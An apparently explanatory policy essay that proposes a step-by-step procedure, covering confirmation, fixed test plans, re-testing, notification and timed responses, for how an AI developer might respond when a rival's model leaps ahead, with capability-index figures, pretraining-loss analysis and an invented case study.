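An agreement could have METR, which already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, report only whether each company had kept to the limit. This would reduce the antitrust risk, because the rivals would not see each other's plans. Google, Meta and xAI would have to admit evaluators on similar terms. Otherwise, evaluators could detect cheating only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

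Developers who never join limit how long a slowdown can last. Suppose the members are six months ahead of the best outsider and pause development for nine months. If the outsider keeps up its pace, for the last three months the most capable model belongs to a company not bound by the agreement. The agreement would still have prevented nine months of danger from the members' own models. Outsiders might also progress more slowly, since some train their models on the leaders' outputs.

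The most important developers outside such an agreement would be Chinese. Alberto thinks Chinese companies are too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead, and Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. If they are right, American companies could slow down for a while without China's agreement. But neither can say how quickly Chinese developers would advance once the Americans stopped, and a longer pause would need Chinese cooperation. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping, China's leader, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

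Amodei has ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible, that common testing before release would be harder, and that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which limited the possible destruction but left each country able to deter the other. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which wouldn't require either country to slow down.

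## A response procedure for a rival's leap, step by step

Without a binding agreement on pace, a developer that sees a rival leap ahead has to decide alone how to respond, and no established protocol for that decision appears to exist. The seven steps below combine clauses from existing policies with published proposals and inference, and the time limits are all inference.

| Step | Time limit | Main basis |
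|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the leap with independent evidence | 3 days for a first answer | Published proposal |
| 2. Classify it as internal, released, or released without comparable safeguards | 5 days | Inference |
| 3. Keep release gates and test periods fixed | From the first hour until step 7 | Inference |
| 4. Re-test the company's own models with any new technique | 2 weeks for quick tests | Published proposal |
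| 5. Tighten security and misuse monitoring | 1 day | Inference |
| 6. Inform the board, evaluators and government | 1 week | Inference |
| 7. Hold, match safeguards, delay, adjust or assist | Before the next release decision | Existing clauses |

Any employee with credible evidence of a leap should be able to start the procedure by telling one named person, such as the head of safety. The company may not reduce its tests or safeguards before step 7, so starting the procedure by mistake would do little harm.

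### Confirming the leap

The company first needs to know whether the rival's model is really better, at what, and by how much. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that outside assessors rerun a developer's test results when they are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This advice is meant for developers checking their own models, but it suits a rival's leap equally well. Reruns can expose scoring errors, or show that a result depended on small details of the prompt.

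Assessors ideally need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original test, but a rival may supply neither. A company can partly solve this problem by asking its usual evaluator to run both companies' models on tasks that neither developer has seen, with the same tools and computing budget.

The rival's safeguards can distort the result. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026, Fable 5 refused risky questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Evaluators had to choose between scoring Fable 5 alone and scoring what a customer would get. A company facing a leap needs both scores, because the first shows how far the rival has advanced and the second shows what the public can now do.

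A sensible standard for confirming a leap is to require two independent measures, including a hands-on test of the dangerous capability, because a single measure can be unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the new model might have been no better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for an acceleration on four measures and found none on one of them, perhaps because models had only five attempts and no outside tools on that test.

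### How big was the lead in November 2026?

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap was worth

5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months of progress.

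The answer depends heavily on the assumed pace:

| Pace | Points a year | Time equal to 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 | 14 | 4.3 months |
| From GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 | About 23 | 2.6 months |
| Recent trend for Anthropic's models, on the company's own version of the index | 29 | 2.1 months |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's score of 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and is approximate because Epoch AI revises its scores slightly over time. The last row uses the trend that dprkay applied to METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026).

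Even 4.3 months overstates the leap, because a leap is an advance beyond the trend. GPT-6 Astra had come out 67 days earlier, and at 14 points a year the best score would have risen by about 2.6 points in that time anyway. That leaves 2.4 points, or about two months of unexpected progress. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for the earlier Fable 5 ran from 158 to 169, more than twice as wide as the full 5-point gap.

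On November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index. OpenAI can't have built the model in eight days, so it must have been close behind all along, and the apparent gap came largely from the timing of the two releases. If OpenAI had responded on November 9 by cutting two weeks of tests, it would have taken a risk to close a gap that its next model was about to close anyway.

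Most leads have been short. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These figures are for single models, so a company can stay ahead longer by replacing its leading model with a better one. They still suggest that a developer that has been overtaken should not be quick to assume it has fallen permanently behind.

### Pretraining loss as a signal from inside a company

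A public score may come months after the rival began using its model internally. Pretraining loss is available earlier, because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. OpenAI has proposed a perplexity measure based on this loss.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, gives the company's record as log-perplexity, measured on its own code. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, a model with log-perplexity *L* gives the correct next token an average probability of e^(−L). (The average is a geometric mean.)

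| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

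How a rival should respond depends partly on what caused the bend, and explanations differ. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to AI's help with research. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in which case the gain may be a one-off. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes a similar argument about Anthropic, whose index scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, so Anthropic may have been getting the same boost from reasoning models a year later. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports a different best guess from METR's review, that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the company's speed-up.

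A one-off gain still produces a stronger model that people need to test. A continuing acceleration is worse, because the rival's next model will also come sooner than expected.

Loss also misses some leaps entirely, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set out the drawbacks of using loss to limit development. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

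| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rival watching only loss would have missed the advance from GPT-4o to o3 and treated GPT-4.5 as the leap. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but two capability indexes did not. To explain this gap, METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

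Computing power is no more dependable as a sign of a rival's leap. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rival therefore does not need an unusually large training run to get ahead.

Companies can compare losses directly if they use the same text and divide it into tokens the same way. Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a result of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, in the same range as the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

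The main weakness of loss as an alarm is that companies choose when to publish it. OpenAI released its record about nine months after the bend. METR learned that Anthropic had three internal models better than any public one only because the company gave it 11 weeks of access. Anthropic does promise to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Competitors should watch for these analyses, although the 30 days start only once Anthropic makes that determination.

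### Classifying it and keeping the tests fixed

Steps 2 and 3 keep the company from acting too hastily. The classification matters because only a release without comparable safeguards could justify loosening the company's own precautions. If the company can't establish within five days how good the rival's safeguards are, it should treat them as comparable to its own. Otherwise, failing to investigate would give it a reason to loosen its precautions. It should reconsider the classification if the rival releases an internal model, publishes the model's weights or changes its safeguards.

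On the day the procedure starts, the head of safety saves a copy of the current test plan and sends it to an outside evaluator. The plan lists each test, its minimum length, the checkpoint to be tested, the result that would count as crossing a threshold, and the people who must approve the release. After that, the company may add staff, computing power or tests, but may not remove a test, shorten it or move a threshold. If the company launches early, the evaluator can compare the saved plan with the tests the company ran, a comparison that outsiders have lacked in earlier races.

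No published policy appears to freeze the test plan when a rival moves ahead, which is why step 3 counts as inference.

### Re-testing, tightening security and telling people

In step 4, the company should retest its own models with any technique the rival reveals, which might be better agent software, a new way of prompting or a training method that outsiders can copy. It should start with its released models, since criminals can try the technique on them that same day, then test models in internal use and finally the model awaiting release. This step follows the AI Security Institute's suggestion to retest models after outside advances. OpenAI also promises to reassess its safeguards when new evidence emerges.

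If a model the company has already released now crosses a threshold, the company has an urgent safety problem, whatever it decides about the rival. It should restrict that model before it works on the next launch.

Step 5 depends on the kind of leap. If the rival has released a model that is better at hacking, the company should expect stronger attacks on its own network, install overdue security updates and further limit who can reach its weights. It should also look for customers who turn to its models after the rival's model has refused them. If the rival is using the new model only internally, the greater danger is that the company's own staff will rush an unfinished model into research to catch up, so internal monitoring deserves the most attention.

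In step 6, the head of safety sends the same short account to the board, the company's evaluators and the relevant government agency. It covers the evidence, the classification and what remains unknown. The closest existing rule is Anthropic's promise to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly on training and capability tests. A separate message to the rival should cover only threats, because discussing release dates could break competition law.

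### Choosing a response

Each response in step 7 needs a named decider, written reasons, a public notice and an expiry date.

| Response | When it fits | Who decides | What happens on expiry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold to the existing plan | The leap does not change the risk from the company's own models | The usual release deciders | They make the planned release decision | Inference |
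| Match the rival's safeguards | The rival has better protection that the company could adopt | The head of safety | The head of safety reports whether the company has caught up | Anthropic's policy |
| Delay | New tests show a danger that existing safeguards do not cover | The chief executive and head of safety | They decide again, and the model stays unreleased until they do | Anthropic's policy |
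| Adjust one safeguard | The rival's model already gives the same people the same dangerous help | The board, after outside confirmation | The stronger safeguard returns | OpenAI's framework |
| Assist the rival | The rival is careful and close to AGI | The board | The board reviews whether the rival is still careful | OpenAI's 2018 Charter |

Existing clauses lack these expiry rules, which are probably the most useful addition. A company that loosens a safeguard in an emergency has little reason to restore it later, because customers will have got used to the change. If the original safeguard returns automatically after 30 days, someone has to argue for extending the change.

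The table also makes loosening harder to approve than delay. OpenAI's framework lets its leadership decide on an adjustment. The table gives that decision to the board, which is closer to Anthropic's rule for cases where marginal risk plays a major role.

The public notice can leave out dangerous details, but it should give the response, the reason and the expiry date. Listed companies need a draft that their lawyers have approved in advance, so that they don't have to work out what they can publish during an emergency. In November, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might have to wait until December 14 to publish its loss figures because of the quiet period after its stock market listing. Kaplan published the loss curve on December 4, so the restriction was less of an obstacle than Mowshowitz feared.

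### An invented case, three weeks before release

Alder, an imaginary developer, plans to release a new model on March 22, 2027. An outside evaluator is due to finish testing it on March 19. Alder's threshold for dangerous cyber capability is taking over a simulated company network in 15 of 50 runs. The new model has succeeded in 12. Castor, a rival developer, then leaps ahead.

| Date | What happens | What Alder does |
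|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Castor releases a model that scores 8 points above the previous best, along with agent software that anyone can download | The head of safety starts the procedure and sends the evaluator the test plan |
| March 2 | Attackers begin sharing Castor's software | Security staff install updates and limit access to Alder's weights |
| March 4 | The evaluator gives both companies' models equal computing budgets and finds a gap of 5 points | Alder confirms a lead of about four months |
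| March 5 | Castor's model refuses most requests for attacks, but outsiders can't check how Castor monitors its users | Alder treats the safeguards as comparable and informs its board, evaluator and government |
| March 10 | With Castor's software, Alder's current public model succeeds in 19 of 50 runs, up from 4 | Alder restricts advanced cyber work to verified defenders |
| March 12 | The head of sales asks to release the new model on March 15 | The head of safety refuses, because the saved plan runs to March 19 |
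| March 15 | With Castor's software, the new model succeeds in 31 of 50 runs | Staff begin strengthening its safeguards |
| March 17 | The evaluator asks for two more weeks | The chief executive and head of safety delay the release to April 12 and publish their reasons |
| April 9 | The new safeguards pass their tests | The same two people approve a release with restricted cyber access |
| April 12 | The delay expires | Alder releases the model |

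Without step 4, Alder would have released a model it believed was below the threshold, based on tests that were sound on February 28 but out of date a day later. Castor's lead created the commercial pressure, but Alder's reason for delay was the effect of Castor's software on Alder's own models.

The three-week delay is small compared with the rival's lead. The best score rises by 14 points a year, or about 0.8 points in three weeks, and Alder is already 5 points behind. Shortening the tests by a week would have gained Alder less than 0.3 points.

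If Castor had only announced an internal model, Alder would have had no software to try or model to test. It would probably have tightened security, informed the same people and kept to March 22. If Castor had published its weights with no working safeguards, Alder's leaders might have asked the board to loosen the new cyber restrictions. The board would need evidence that Castor's model helped the same attackers at least as much, and any change would lapse after 30 days.

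### Where it could fail, and how a drill would show it

A false alarm is the most likely failure. The rival's lead might come from a larger computing budget, leaked test answers or an accident of release dates. Under this procedure, a false alarm takes some staff time and extra testing. It becomes dangerous only if the company uses it to justify an adjustment, so an adjustment should require more evidence than the other choices.

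Safeguards that nobody can verify, such as a rival's monitoring of its users, are harder to deal with. Two companies with the same embedded evaluator could agree in advance to let it report only whether each company's safeguards for this capability meet a named standard. METR's current confidentiality rules would not allow even this limited disclosure. The companies would also need to choose the standard first, since the Frontier Model Forum warns that a lack of common technical standards makes evaluators' results hard to compare.

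Commercial pressure could defeat the procedure, because the chief executive who wants to catch up may also make the final decision. METR reviewed Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to ETV Bharat. Nothing suggests that this changed the findings, but it shows that a decision about risk can coincide with one worth billions of dollars. The head of safety therefore needs the power to refuse a shorter test, and the board should hear directly from that person.

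Staff also need a way to report breaches without going through either of them. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. A developer could apply the same rule to whoever confirms a rival's leap.

A company can look for these weaknesses with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident as if it were real. The organisers might start with an impressive but misleading benchmark score, withhold information about the rival's safeguards, and have someone play a major customer who threatens to leave. They would record how long confirmation took, whether anyone noticed the unequal computing budgets, whether the test plan stayed the same, and whether the people named to make decisions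 could be reached. A second session a month later could check whether staff had restored any safeguard they loosened.

The events of November 2026 would make a good exercise because the outcome is known. Staff would receive only what OpenAI could have known about Fable 5.2 on November 9, including the state of OpenAI's own next model, and would have one day to choose a response. A team that votes to shorten its tests can then read what Epoch AI reported eight days later. The exercise can't reproduce the fear of losing real customers, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. It should include the chief executive and the head of sales, because they are the most likely to press for an earlier launch.
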